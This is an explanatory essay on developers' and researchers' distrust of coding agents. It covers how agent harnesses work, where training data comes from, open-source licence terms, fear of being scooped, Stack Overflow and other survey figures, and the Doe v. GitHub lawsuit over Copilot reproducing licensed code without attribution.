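# Why developers and researchers distrust coding agents: job loss, uncredited training data and being scooped

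## Coding agents, the human work they are built from, and two kinds of distrust

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, writes and runs code, and carries out multi-step programming tasks with little supervision. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained to continue text using an enormous body of human writing, much of it code. Many programmers and academics use these agents but distrust them or the companies behind them.

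Developers and researchers have three recurring complaints. Programmers fear displacement, meaning that agents will take over their jobs or tasks, including entry-level jobs. People whose code, answers and papers became training data, the material a model learns from, object that companies used their work without credit or pay. Researchers fear scooping, meaning that an AI company will publish work its customers were doing with its tools before they do, or take the credit for it.

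### From a request to a finished change

Suppose a web shop's program charges tax twice on some orders, causing one of its automated tests to fail. A developer opens an agent in the project's folder and asks it to fix the failing test. The model only takes in and puts out text, so a surrounding program, usually called a harness, acts on the developer's computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works at OpenAI. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the folder and of what the agent may do there, and finally the developer's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

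The agent fixes the bug by repeating that loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence for this kind of request: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Here the error might point to the function that adds up an order, and a search might find a second function that has already added the tax. The agent deletes the duplicate line. If the tests pass, the model writes a short report and the developer takes over. If they fail, the new error is added to the prompt and the loop continues. In long tasks, it can run for hundreds of tool calls.

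By the end, the prompt contains much more than the developer typed, including the commands, their results and the text of the files the agent read. In the usual setup, the harness has sent all of this to the AI company's servers. The record of such an exchange, called a user session, can therefore include large parts of an unfinished project.

Some agents need even less supervision. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works on its own after a developer assigns it an issue, which is a bug report or request on a project's page. The agent runs on a temporary machine for up to 59 minutes. It edits a separate branch of the code, runs the tests there, and can open a pull request, which proposes merging the change and lets other people review it.

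On 29 June 2021, GitHub released a preview of the first Copilot, an autocomplete tool that suggested the next line or a whole function as the programmer typed. According to the preview's web page, *Your AI pair programmer* (GitHub, 2021), Copilot did not test its suggestions, which might not run, and in a file of more than a few hundred lines it used only the text just before the cursor. GitHub tested it on Python functions from open-source projects with their bodies blanked out. Copilot filled them in correctly 43% of the time on the first attempt and 57% of the time when given ten attempts. Someone still had to notice a bug, work out where the fix belonged and check that it worked. An agent now does most of this work, which a junior programmer might otherwise do.

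### Where human work enters a model

Anthropic's *Model training notice* publicly explains how the company trains Claude in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast quantity of text to predict the next token, a short chunk of text. In post-training, it produces several answers to the same prompt, human reviewers rate them, and further training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Both stages use people's work, often without their knowledge.

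Pre-training draws heavily on public material. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has been enforcing a rule that makers of general-purpose models publish a summary of what they trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The data includes source code, Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages) and material that OpenAI's crawler collected from places such as academic repositories and community sites. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the same size range. It lists Common Crawl, datasets from the code-hosting site GitHub, and open-source software that Anthropic's crawler found.

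Both companies say their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit (Anthropic adds "where appropriate"). But the website's owner controls that file, so programmers who post code on someone else's platform can't set its rules.

It is harder to say how much of any one person's code survives in the finished model. Anthropic says in its notice that models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. It also mentions steps that "help reduce the likelihood" of a model reproducing its training material, so it evidently does not rule reproduction out. Either way, the patterns a model learns are not labeled with the names of the people who wrote the code.

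Companies get other text by contract. Anthropic reports commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. The EU's form offers a yes or a no on this point, but OpenAI ticked "other" and described partnerships that may give it access to archives closed to the public. The party that signs such a deal can be a publisher or forum owner rather than the person who wrote the text.

Paid feedback is different because the contributors knowingly do the work for an agreed price. Mercor, a firm that recruits experts for AI companies, offers engineers $70 to $150 an hour. Its *Exceptional Software Engineers (Coding Agent Experience)* page describes the work as writing a problem based on a system the engineer has built, with a reference answer, or grading a model's code and flagging where it would pass review but fail in real use. Fortune (2026) cites Mercor's claim that it pays experts in all fields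 a total of about $2 million a day, and discusses this alongside the disappearance of entry-level office jobs. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Google managers learned that OpenAI was using programmers from Turing, another such firm, and asked Turing whether the same job for Google would take 500, 800 or 1,000 people.

Human work also enters training by a less obvious route, the history of open-source projects. When a volunteer reports a bug and another fixes it, the project keeps the report, the fix and usually a test that shows the fix works. Together, these provide nearly everything needed for an exercise that can be marked automatically. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on the Chinese model of the same name, describes how real bug reports and their fixes were turned into more than 10,000 such exercises, from thousands of projects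 in nine programming languages. The model attempts the repair, the tests check the result, and training reinforces what worked.

*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper way to do much the same, developed at Microsoft Research. The researchers take a fix that a project has already merged and undo it in today's version of the code, restoring the old bug. They keep the task only if its tests pass on the working code, fail when the fix is removed and pass again when it is restored. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in both the original and the reconstructed form, so the reconstructed tasks seem to be about as hard as the originals. This kind of training uses the volunteers' work to set the tasks and grade the answers, even if the model never copies a line of their code, so complaints only about copying overlook this use.

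The last source of training data is the people using the product. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra includes individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, and Anthropic's includes chats and coding sessions from users who allow it. GitHub began using individual Copilot customers' interactions on 24 April 2026, unless they opt out, because data from Microsoft's employees had already led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. OpenAI says it filters training data to reduce personal information. Such a filter can remove a name or an e-mail address, but it may well leave in an unpublished idea, which is not personal information.

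None of these documents lets a programmer find out whether a model was trained on a particular project. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed the EU summaries and reported in August that no company had named the specific websites it crawled, although the official template asks for domain names (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra also gives only types of site. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives that summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives the one for Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The public-interest Swiss model Apertus gets an A and an A+, so fuller disclosure is at least possible, though its developers have no commercial lead to protect.

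### What open-source licences ask for

Whoever writes public code normally holds the copyright, and can use an open-source licence to give anyone permission to use, change and pass on the code on certain terms. These licences fall roughly into two families, permissive and copyleft.

The MIT licence is short and permissive. Anyone may copy the code, alter it, build it into a product and sell the product, as long as every copy or substantial portion of the code carries the author's copyright notice and the text of the licence. Few users of the product will open the file that contains this credit, but the licence still requires it.

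The GNU General Public License, or GPL, is the best-known copyleft licence. It too requires copyright notices to stay in place, and anyone who distributes a modified version must mark it as modified and give a date. It goes further by requiring anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code to offer the whole program's source code under the GPL, so that improvements stay open to everyone. These duties begin only with distribution, so a company can modify GPL code and run it privately without publishing anything.

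Neither licence requires payment, and both allow commercial use. The complaint about work taken "without credit or pay" is therefore stronger on credit than on pay. A programmer who used the MIT licence asked for credit but not money, and has to argue for payment on other grounds, perhaps that nobody in 2010 could have guessed what they were giving away. Even the claim to credit is uncertain, because both licences date from a time when reuse meant copying a program or a piece of one. The lawsuit over Copilot is partly about whether the same conditions apply to a model that has learned from the code.

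### Why being first matters to researchers

Academics rely on citation and priority for credit, and rarely on licences. Priority is the convention that recognition for a result goes to whoever obtained it first, which in practice usually means whoever first made it public. Many researchers post a preprint, a paper put online before any journal has reviewed it, partly to establish when they made their result public.

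Under this convention, if two groups spend three years on the same problem and solve it a month apart, the later one may struggle to publish at all, even though its proof is just as correct and took as much work. Universities and funding bodies choose people largely by what they have published, so being scooped does more harm to a doctoral student, who may have only one project, than to a professor with a dozen.

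Rivals often reach the same result independently, and academics have long accepted being scooped in this way as bad luck. They do not accept someone, such as a referee, using a confidential draft to get there first. AI companies have made the two cases harder to tell apart. A company may sell a mathematician the tool, hold a record of the session and have its own staff working on the same problem. If it then announces a result, the mathematician cannot easily tell whether the staff reached it independently or used the session.

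### Doubting the code and doubting the company

People who distrust a coding agent may doubt that its code or answers are correct (distrust of the output) or that the company behind it will treat users, contributors and workers fairly (distrust of the maker). People say "I don't trust it" in both cases, and a survey question about trust in AI can measure either.

Software researchers have mostly studied the first kind of distrust. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a decision to rely on an agent's work under risk, and shows how the grounds for trust depend on the situation. If a developer reads a patch before accepting it, the patch's correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most. If an agent commits the same patch without review, the main concern is the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. The framework deliberately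 leaves out ethical alignment because it concerns "agent conduct in general rather than a specific reliance relationship". That omission is sensible enough for deciding whether to merge a patch, but it means that someone could find every condition in the framework met and still have all three of the complaints above.

Distrust of the output alone is easy to find. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reports on 159 freelance developers who did a programming task full of security traps, a third of them without AI and the rest with the free or paid version of Google's Gemini. Eleven of the Gemini users described checking its output against their own knowledge. One, who had tested the code at every step, wrote that "it is not safe to trust code generated by Gemini blindly". This objection is to the code, not Google's conduct. On average, the Gemini users still adopted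 a little over half of its suggestions. Another participant relied on the code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

A developer can also trust an agent's output and still resent how the agent was built. The maintainer of a popular library might use an agent every day and merge its fixes once the tests pass, yet resent that the company trained it on her library without credit. Fear of being scooped even depends on the output being good, because a model that cannot prove theorems cannot publish a proof before a researcher does. The same is largely true of fear for one's job, although an employer can also cut staff because it wrongly believes an agent can do their work.

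A better model gives people less reason to doubt the code but, if anything, more reason to worry about the company. The two doubts also call for different evidence. A developer who suspects a patch can run the tests, read the change or ask a colleague to look. But if she has turned off the use of her sessions for training, she has no comparable way to check that the company respects her choice, and has to rely on its word or on an outsider with access to its systems.

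## What surveys and interviews say about distrust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has surveyed developers every year since 2011 and asked about AI since 2023. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,428 people who gave their view of AI tools at work, 62% were favourable, 21.5% were unfavourable and the rest were neutral or unsure. Among daily users, 71% were favourable, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

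In a Stack Overflow survey, 14,304 people chose among six answers to describe how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work. Most trusted it only under certain conditions.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
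| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

All of these answers are about the output, so nobody could use them to report distrust of the maker.

### The claim that trust rose from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows of the table and reports that more than 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The sum is right, but the two percentages aren't comparable because the question and the answer options changed.

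Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output (3.1% highly and 29.6% somewhat), while 46% distrusted it (19.6% highly and 26.1% somewhat). About a fifth neither trusted nor distrusted it.

A developer who often finds mistakes in an agent's code, and therefore tests all of it, would probably have said in 2025 that she somewhat distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 the answer that fits her best is that she trusts output she can easily verify, which puts her among the 87% even though her opinion and habits haven't changed. Comparing only the 22.9% who trust AI for "many tasks" with the 33% of 2025 would make trust appear to fall, but that comparison would be no more valid.

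The starting figure of 31% is also odd. Stack Overflow's results page puts trust in 2025 at 33%, while its blog post on the same survey, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (Stack Overflow, 2025), puts it at 29%. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said about 30% in an interview, McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*. The company did publish a figure of 31% in the press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (Stack Overflow, 2025), but that was the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024. Someone may have mistaken it for the share who trusted AI in 2025.

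The question about attitudes changed less and is probably a better guide. The favourable share rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, and the unfavourable share from 20.4% to 21.5%. Attitudes would probably have moved more if trust had nearly tripled in a year. The "very favourable" group grew from 22.9% to 31.6%, but Stack Overflow also renamed the answer below it from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some contented users to choose the top answer instead.

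Opinion changed much more a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows the favourable share falling from 72.0% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025, while the unfavourable share rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. Over the same period, distrust of AI's accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. There is little sign that the developers who came to view AI tools unfavourably have since changed their minds.

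### Who answers, and who asks

Anyone can take the Stack Overflow survey, and the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and e-mail list. The respondents are therefore not a random sample, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, and frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. It is less likely to reach programmers who stopped visiting once a chatbot could answer their questions, or who left in anger after Stack Overflow licensed their answers to AI companies, which led contributors to protest in 2024.

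The 2026 trust figures may also leave out people who refuse to use AI. In 2025, 21.5% of those who answered the question about use were not using AI tools, and most of them had no plans to start. In 2026, only 74 people answered the trust question by saying they were unsure or did not use AI. Some non-users may have said they did not trust it, but others may have skipped the question, or Stack Overflow may not have shown it to them. Fewer than half of the survey's respondents answered the trust question in 2026, compared with about two-thirds in 2025. People who object to the companies on principle are presumably among the most likely to avoid the tools, so the figures may underrepresent them.

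Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its archive of answers as data for AI, advertising it as "decades of verified, technical knowledge to boost AI performance and trust". Doubts about AI's accuracy make that product look more valuable, and Chandrasekar used the announcement of the 2025 results to argue for AI that relies on curated knowledge bases. The 87% claim doesn't serve that interest, so the slant isn't consistent. The company also publishes each respondent's answers without identifying details, so outsiders can redo its calculations.

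In a smaller survey about learning, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust in the results was the top barrier to learning with AI, named by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users. According to daily.dev's summary, about 900 developers answered the survey and OpenAI was a partner in it. The gap between daily and weekly users may exist because people learn to trust a tool by using it, or because those who distrust it use it less.

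Some developers outside Stack Overflow's audience also distrust the output. Solidity is a language for programs that run on blockchains, where a bug can directly lose people money. In the 2025 survey of developers who use it, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output, very close to Stack Overflow's 46%.

Trust varies far more by country. In Stack Overflow's 2025 figures, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 41% in Ukraine, 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. Developers in all four countries can use much the same models, so their answers must depend on more than how often the code is wrong. They may also depend on the kind of work developers do, what they expect AI to do for their careers, or how readily they say they trust anything.

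### The complaints depend on the question

In 2025 Stack Overflow asked what problems people had run into when using AI tools. Of those who answered, 66% chose solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes longer. (The company's blog post attaches the two percentages to the wrong complaints.) None of the listed answers was about licences, credit or the conduct of AI companies. People could only raise such complaints by writing them in under "other", where 11.6% entered something.

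TokyoDev, a job site for developers in Japan, did offer such answers. Its *AI usage* (2025) ranks the main drawbacks of AI tools, of which each respondent could choose up to three. Inaccuracy came first, followed by code quality and lack of context. Privacy was fourth, ethical concerns fifth and environmental impact sixth. Copyright came tenth, last among the named options.

Developers' complaints about the output rank far above their objections to how companies built the model, but the ranking isn't a count of how many hold something against the company, because each respondent could choose only three answers. A developer who is fed up with invented functions, sloppy code and missing context has no choices left for the training data. Someone who does object to uncredited training could reasonably tick either "ethical concerns" or "copyright concerns", which divides those objections between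 two options.

The worries web developers report appear to depend on whether they are asked about AI tools or about AI in general. The 7,258 respondents to the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey answered separate questions about each. When asked about the tools, 64% named hallucinations and inaccuracies, 53% poor code quality and 38% lack of context, according to CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement*. When asked about the risks of AI in general, they ranked job loss first and military use also high, as the survey's organiser reports in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026).

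These respondents said that AI wrote 54% of their code, up from 28% among the previous year's respondents. The organisers warn, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, that a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it and care about it. If anything, the respondents' worry about jobs is more striking because they already use the tools.

Other answers could concern either the agent's output or its maker. In 2025, 81% of Stack Overflow's respondents agreed that they had concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents. Strong agreement was almost as common (56.1%) as it was for concern about agents' accuracy (57.1%). Respondents could have agreed because they worried that an agent would paste a password into a public file, which would be a fault in its work, or because they distrusted the AI company and worried that it would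 keep a record of the session and train on it.

The demand for sources is ambiguous in the same way. In 2026, about 93% of those who answered said it was at least somewhat important that AI cite its sources (52.1% very important, 26.5% important and 14.0% somewhat important). Stack Overflow presents this as a wish to check whether an answer is right. A link helps with that, but it also credits whoever wrote the original answer. In its blog post on the results, Stack Overflow complains that AI tools use its contributors' answers without always giving them the credit they deserve. Some of the 93% surely want links for that reason, but the survey doesn't show how many.

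### Jobs, craft and identity

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 64% of developers said that AI was not a threat to their job, down from 68% in 2024. The other 36% includes people who were unsure as well as those who saw a threat. Among respondents who were still learning to code, the share who saw a threat was 15.0% in both years, while the share who were unsure fell from 27.1% to 21.3%. In TokyoDev's 2025 survey, 19% of developers saw AI as a threat to their job security.

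The mood in 2026 looks worse, although the newer figures come from different surveys. Devographics, which runs several yearly surveys of web developers, collected 5,463 responses between July and September for *State of Devs 2026* (Devographics, 2026). About 26% thought it somewhat or very likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Nearly one in ten had lost a job to layoffs in the previous nine months. Around 60% of those who answered a question on their mental state had recently felt more cynical about their work or industry. The career question doesn't mention AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of a shrinking employer or a weak economy.

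Developers can also fear losing work to AI without distrusting the company that makes it. A developer may think Anthropic is honest and still expect her manager to use Claude as a reason not to hire a junior colleague. One web developer quoted by CyberMaterial expected that "companies will rather spend the money on AI than train employees", a complaint plainly about employers. Another reported losing a job as a designer and front-end developer to AI.

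Some of the unease is about the work itself. In 2025, 20% of those who answered Stack Overflow's question about problems with AI tools said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving. JetBrains, which sells programming software with AI features, found that developers would gladly hand over dull tasks and keep the creative and complex ones. In JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers' worries included losing control and losing their sense of professional competence.

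Interviews give a fuller picture of the change in identity, but so far a one-sided one. GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* draws on interviews with developers who now spend their time setting goals for agents and checking the results. Some had once asked themselves, "If I'm not the one writing the code, what am I doing?" GitHub reports that these developers speak of reinventing their craft rather than losing it, and describe themselves as something like creative directors of code.

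That account is believable for the people concerned, but GitHub sells a coding agent and was describing people who had made the change successfully. Someone who tried agents for a month, disliked the work that was left and went back to writing code by hand would not appear among them. GitHub also suggests that nobody can perceive the shift without having gone through it, which discounts the opinion of anyone who declined. Other evidence suggests that the change suits only some people. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, July 2026) described a workforce in which one half felt more capable and more confident because of AI, and the other half felt less sure of their value and of whether there was still a place for them.

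### How much of the distrust concerns the companies

The best-known figures, 46% in 2025 and 12.3% in 2026, are only about the output, because Stack Overflow asked specifically about that. They don't measure trust in OpenAI, Anthropic or GitHub. Stack Overflow reports that slightly more respondents want to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's, but a developer may want to keep using a model simply because it writes better code.

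The 2026 results allow a rough estimate of how many people object to more than unreliable output. While 21.5% were unfavourable to AI tools at work, only 12.8% said that they didn't trust the output for most tasks, were unsure or didn't use AI. If largely the same people answered both questions, at least about 9% dislike using AI at work even though they trust its output some of the time. Some of them may only resent the time spent checking it, which is still a complaint about the output. The rest have other concerns, such as their craft, their jobs or the training data.

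*State of Devs 2026* hints at a larger group. Devographics asked for people's overall opinion of AI, without mentioning tools at work. Its commentary gives 49% positive and 42% negative, but the counts in its chart come to about 50% and 39%. Even 39% is nearly twice Stack Overflow's 21.5%. The samples differ, and an overall opinion of AI can include views on faked videos and power stations as well as on how AI companies behave. Still, the gap is what one would expect if many developers accept the tools but object to other things about AI.

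When asked about using the tools, people complain most often about the output, but a sizeable minority seem to have objections that better output would not remove. We can only guess how many of those objections are to the makers. The samples are also mostly people who write software, so they are a poor guide to academics and to the fear of being scooped. To measure distrust of the maker, a survey would have to ask directly whether people believe that a named company respects their privacy settings, credits the work it learns from and does not take their unpublished ideas. It would also have to reach people who have stopped using the company's products.

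## GitHub Copilot and the lawsuit over public code

For many programmers, the argument over uncredited training data began with the first Copilot. OpenAI trained the model behind it, Codex, on billions of lines of public code, including code hosted on GitHub. (OpenAI later reused the name Codex for its agent.) Microsoft had bought GitHub in 2018 and invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so companies with close financial ties hosted the code, trained on it and sold the result. Copilot had 1.2 million users in June 2022, when GitHub opened it to the public at $10 a month, according to Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which sets out the programmers' case against all three companies.

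GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote in June 2021 that "training ML systems on public data is fair use", meaning a use of copyrighted work that US law allows without permission. He also wrote that Copilot's output belonged to whoever was using it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, asked GitHub and Microsoft for the legal authorities behind this position but, according to the plaintiffs, never got any. A year later the Conservancy stopped using GitHub, largely because of Copilot, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *How GitHub Copilot Could Steer Microsoft Into a Copyright Storm*.

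Programmers objected that Copilot could reproduce their code without the author's name or the licence. GitHub itself had encouraged them to choose a licence, and it displayed that licence on the front page of most projects.

### Code that came back without its licence

Soon after the preview, a programmer showed Copilot reproducing well-known GPL-licensed code from the video game Quake III. Another got it to produce code whose licence allowed use only in free games and required users to include a copy of the licence, which Copilot left out.

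The best-documented case is from October 2022. Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, typed the comment "sparse matrix transpose" into an empty spot in a C++ file. Copilot's top suggestion closely matched code he had published under the LGPL, a less restrictive version of the GPL, and repeated his comments. DevClass, a news site for developers, reported that Davis had switched on GitHub's filter, which is meant to block suggestions that match public code, and got the same result. Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the code was "similar, but different", though he also called the problem tough and asked for solutions.

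A member of the Copilot product team offered a possible innocent explanation on the forum Hacker News. Copilot also reads other files open in the user's editor, so programmers who test it on their own machines may be getting their own code back. That doesn't explain the Davis case very well, because another developer got similar output. The employee's second suggestion, that the code or something very like it appears many times in public repositories, fits better.

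The complaint's examples of copying vary a lot in strength. The lawyers gave Codex the opening of a function called `isEven`, which tests whether a number is even. Codex returned an unusual solution followed by three test lines, the last of which gave the expected answer as "??". In Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, those question marks are a blank for the student to fill in. Nobody writing the function from scratch would include them, so they are good evidence of copying. The lawyers also traced Copilot's answer to the same prompt, the single line `return n % 2 === 0`, to another textbook, but almost any programmer would write it that way, so the match is very weak evidence.

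### How a model comes to repeat what it read

Each time a model predicts the next token in pre-training, the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token a little more likely. When a passage occurs only once among billions of lines, its small adjustments mix with those from similar passages, and the model mostly learns a general pattern, such as how people usually write a loop. If the passage occurs in thousands of files, the process makes the same adjustments thousands of times. The probability of each correct next token can then become so high that the model reproduces the whole passage.

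That certainty has to be very high for a model to reproduce a long passage exactly. Suppose a passage has 60 tokens and the model gives the correct next token a 90% probability at every step. The chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. At 99% per token, it is about 55%. A model can therefore predict a style of code well while rarely quoting existing code, but a modest increase in certainty makes quotation common.

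The plaintiffs relied on *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage is duplicated in the training data, and the length of the original text included in the prompt. Developers can reduce memorisation, but *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, a paper hosted by the Free Software Foundation, says that some is usually unavoidable in large models.

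Duplication also helps to explain why the credit is lost. Programmers usually put the licence notice at the top of a file, perhaps hundreds of lines above the function someone else wants. A model asked for that function continues the function's code and is not especially likely to produce the notice. Some of the copies it learned from may also have lacked the notice. Haverbeke's exercises, for instance, appear in many repositories created by students working through his book.

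In 2021 Copilot sometimes produced licence text, though not always the right text. The plaintiffs say that GitHub altered Copilot to stop this, as a way of hiding where code came from. GitHub says that Copilot tended to output the GPL when a file was empty, so it stopped Copilot from making suggestions until the file had some content.

### GitHub's count of recitations

In *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, GitHub (2021) tried to measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The researcher collected all 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had shown to nearly 300 employees in an internal trial up to 7 May 2021. The suggestions covered 396 "user weeks" (one person using Copilot in one calendar week).

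A program then looked for overlaps of at least 60 "words" with the training data, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. That is roughly six lines, since an average line has about ten. The overlap could include what the user had already typed. Only 473 suggestions, or 0.10%, had an overlap that long.

The researcher sorted these by hand. Removing near-repeats left 185 cases, of which 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way of doing a common job. The researcher classed the other 41 as recitations, meaning that the code or comments had some specific overlap. Recitations made up 0.009% of all suggestions, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot.

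None of the 41 appeared in fewer than ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. They also tended to come at the start of a file, when the model had little context. Both findings agree with the account of memorisation above. They suggest that word-for-word copying most affects programmers whose popular code others have copied into hundreds of projects, and that a programmer whose code exists in only one place is fairly safe from it.

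GitHub was measuring its own product, but it published the matched passages so that others could sort them differently. A bigger limitation is that the search required the same words in the same order. If Copilot changes a variable's name every couple of lines, the overlap never reaches 60 words, even though a person might recognise the source at once. GitHub acknowledged in the study that the tool has trouble detecting some cases with an obvious source. Davis's matrix code, "similar, but different", may well have been one of these cases.

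By 2022 GitHub was giving a higher figure, saying that about 1% of suggestions might contain a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matched the training data. Copilot had not necessarily got worse, since 150 characters is only a few lines and short matches are more common. In *Introducing code referencing for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2023) put matches at less than 1% of suggestions and noted that they were unevenly spread across uses.

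All these figures describe autocomplete, and applying the 2021 rate to the agents of 2026 would be guesswork. Today's models are much larger, which by Carlini's findings should increase memorisation. An agent also writes far more code per request, so each task gives it more chances to reproduce training code. On the other hand, it usually reads much of the project before writing anything, and Copilot reproduced training code most often when it lacked such specific context. Removing duplicates from the training data would also lower the rate.

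### Fifty suggestions a day

Suppose a developer accepts 50 suggestions a day and works 230 days a year, which comes to 11,500 suggestions a year. Suppose also that the suggestions she accepts are as likely to match public code as all the suggestions Copilot shows her.

| What counts as a match | Rate | Expected per year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 60 or more "words" (2021) | 0.10% | 12 | 19 working days |
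| Recitation, after sorting by hand (2021) | 0.009% | 1 | 221 working days |
| Snippet of more than about 150 characters (2022) | about 1% | 115 | 2 working days |

By GitHub's strictest count, a developer using Copilot has about a 65% chance of accepting at least one recitation (a suggestion that repeats code from the training data) in a year, and she probably won't notice it. A company with a hundred such developers should expect about a hundred recitations a year, some of them in products it sells.

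The real number may be lower. GitHub's study counted all the suggestions users were shown, whether or not they accepted them, and they saw more than 1,100 a week on average. Recitations cluster at the top of new files, where Copilot's suggestions are unreliable and developers may reject more of them. But the example does show how the same rate can fairly be called "rare" when considering a single suggestion, as GitHub did, and "routine" when considering more than a million users, as the programmers who sued did.

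### What the programmers sued for

On 3 November 2022 the Joseph Saveri Law Firm and Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. A week later they filed a similar suit for two more programmers (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2022). The case is called *Doe v. GitHub* because the plaintiffs are anonymous. They want to represent everyone whose licensed code the companies used, but these are still the claims of a few individuals.

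The complaint accuses the companies of breaking a contract and removing copyright information, but not of ordinary copyright infringement. Fair use is a defence to infringement, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that it is no defence to the other two claims. By leaving infringement out, they hoped to deprive the companies of their main argument. The omission also made the case unlikely to settle whether training on public code is fair use, a question that American courts have taken up mainly in lawsuits over books.

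The first complaints contained many other claims, including fraud, unfair competition, negligence and breach of privacy. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed several in May 2023 and more later, and by mid-2024 three claims remained.

| Claim | Against | What the plaintiffs allege | After the September 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of copyright information, section 1202(b) | All three companies | Copilot repeats code without names, notices or licence terms | Lost in both courts |
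| Breach of open-source licences | All three companies | The same omission breaks the terms on which the authors shared their code | Alive, no decision on the facts |
| Breach of contract by selling licensed material | GitHub only | GitHub made money from users' code after promising not to | Alive, no decision on the facts |

The licence claim rests on six licences, including MIT, Apache and two versions of the GPL. OpenAI replied that the duty to give credit is a condition of the permission to use the code, so anyone who ignores the duty has no permission at all. The author's remedy would then be to sue for copyright infringement, not breach of contract. If this argument had succeeded, it would have pushed the programmers towards the claim against which the companies could plead fair use.

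Tigar rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). He thought OpenAI was probably right that the terms are conditions, but held that an author may choose which kind of lawsuit to bring when someone breaks them. The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, and the programmers still have to prove that the companies broke the licences.

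### Must the copy be identical?

Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects "copyright management information", which includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use. It forbids anyone to intentionally remove or alter this information without authority, or to distribute copies of a work knowing that someone has removed it. The person must also know, or have good reason to know, that doing so will help or hide an infringement. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sets out the wording in lecture slides.

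The claim over missing credit was the valuable one because the law sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and plaintiffs don't have to prove what the credit was worth. The plaintiffs' lawyers assumed that 1% of Copilot's users had each received licensed code once, and counted three violations each time. That made 36,000 violations, or $90 million to $900 million in damages.

Several courts in the western United States had held that the section doesn't cover code that is only nearly the same. They reasoned that leaving out the author's name counts as removing it only when the copy is identical. A federal court in Texas had disagreed in 2023, holding that the law isn't limited to identical copies. The Texas reading suited the programmers better, because they had conceded in their complaint that Copilot produces modified versions more often than exact ones. Requiring identical copies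 also seems to reward trivial changes, since Copilot could drop the author's name, rename one variable and avoid liability under the section.

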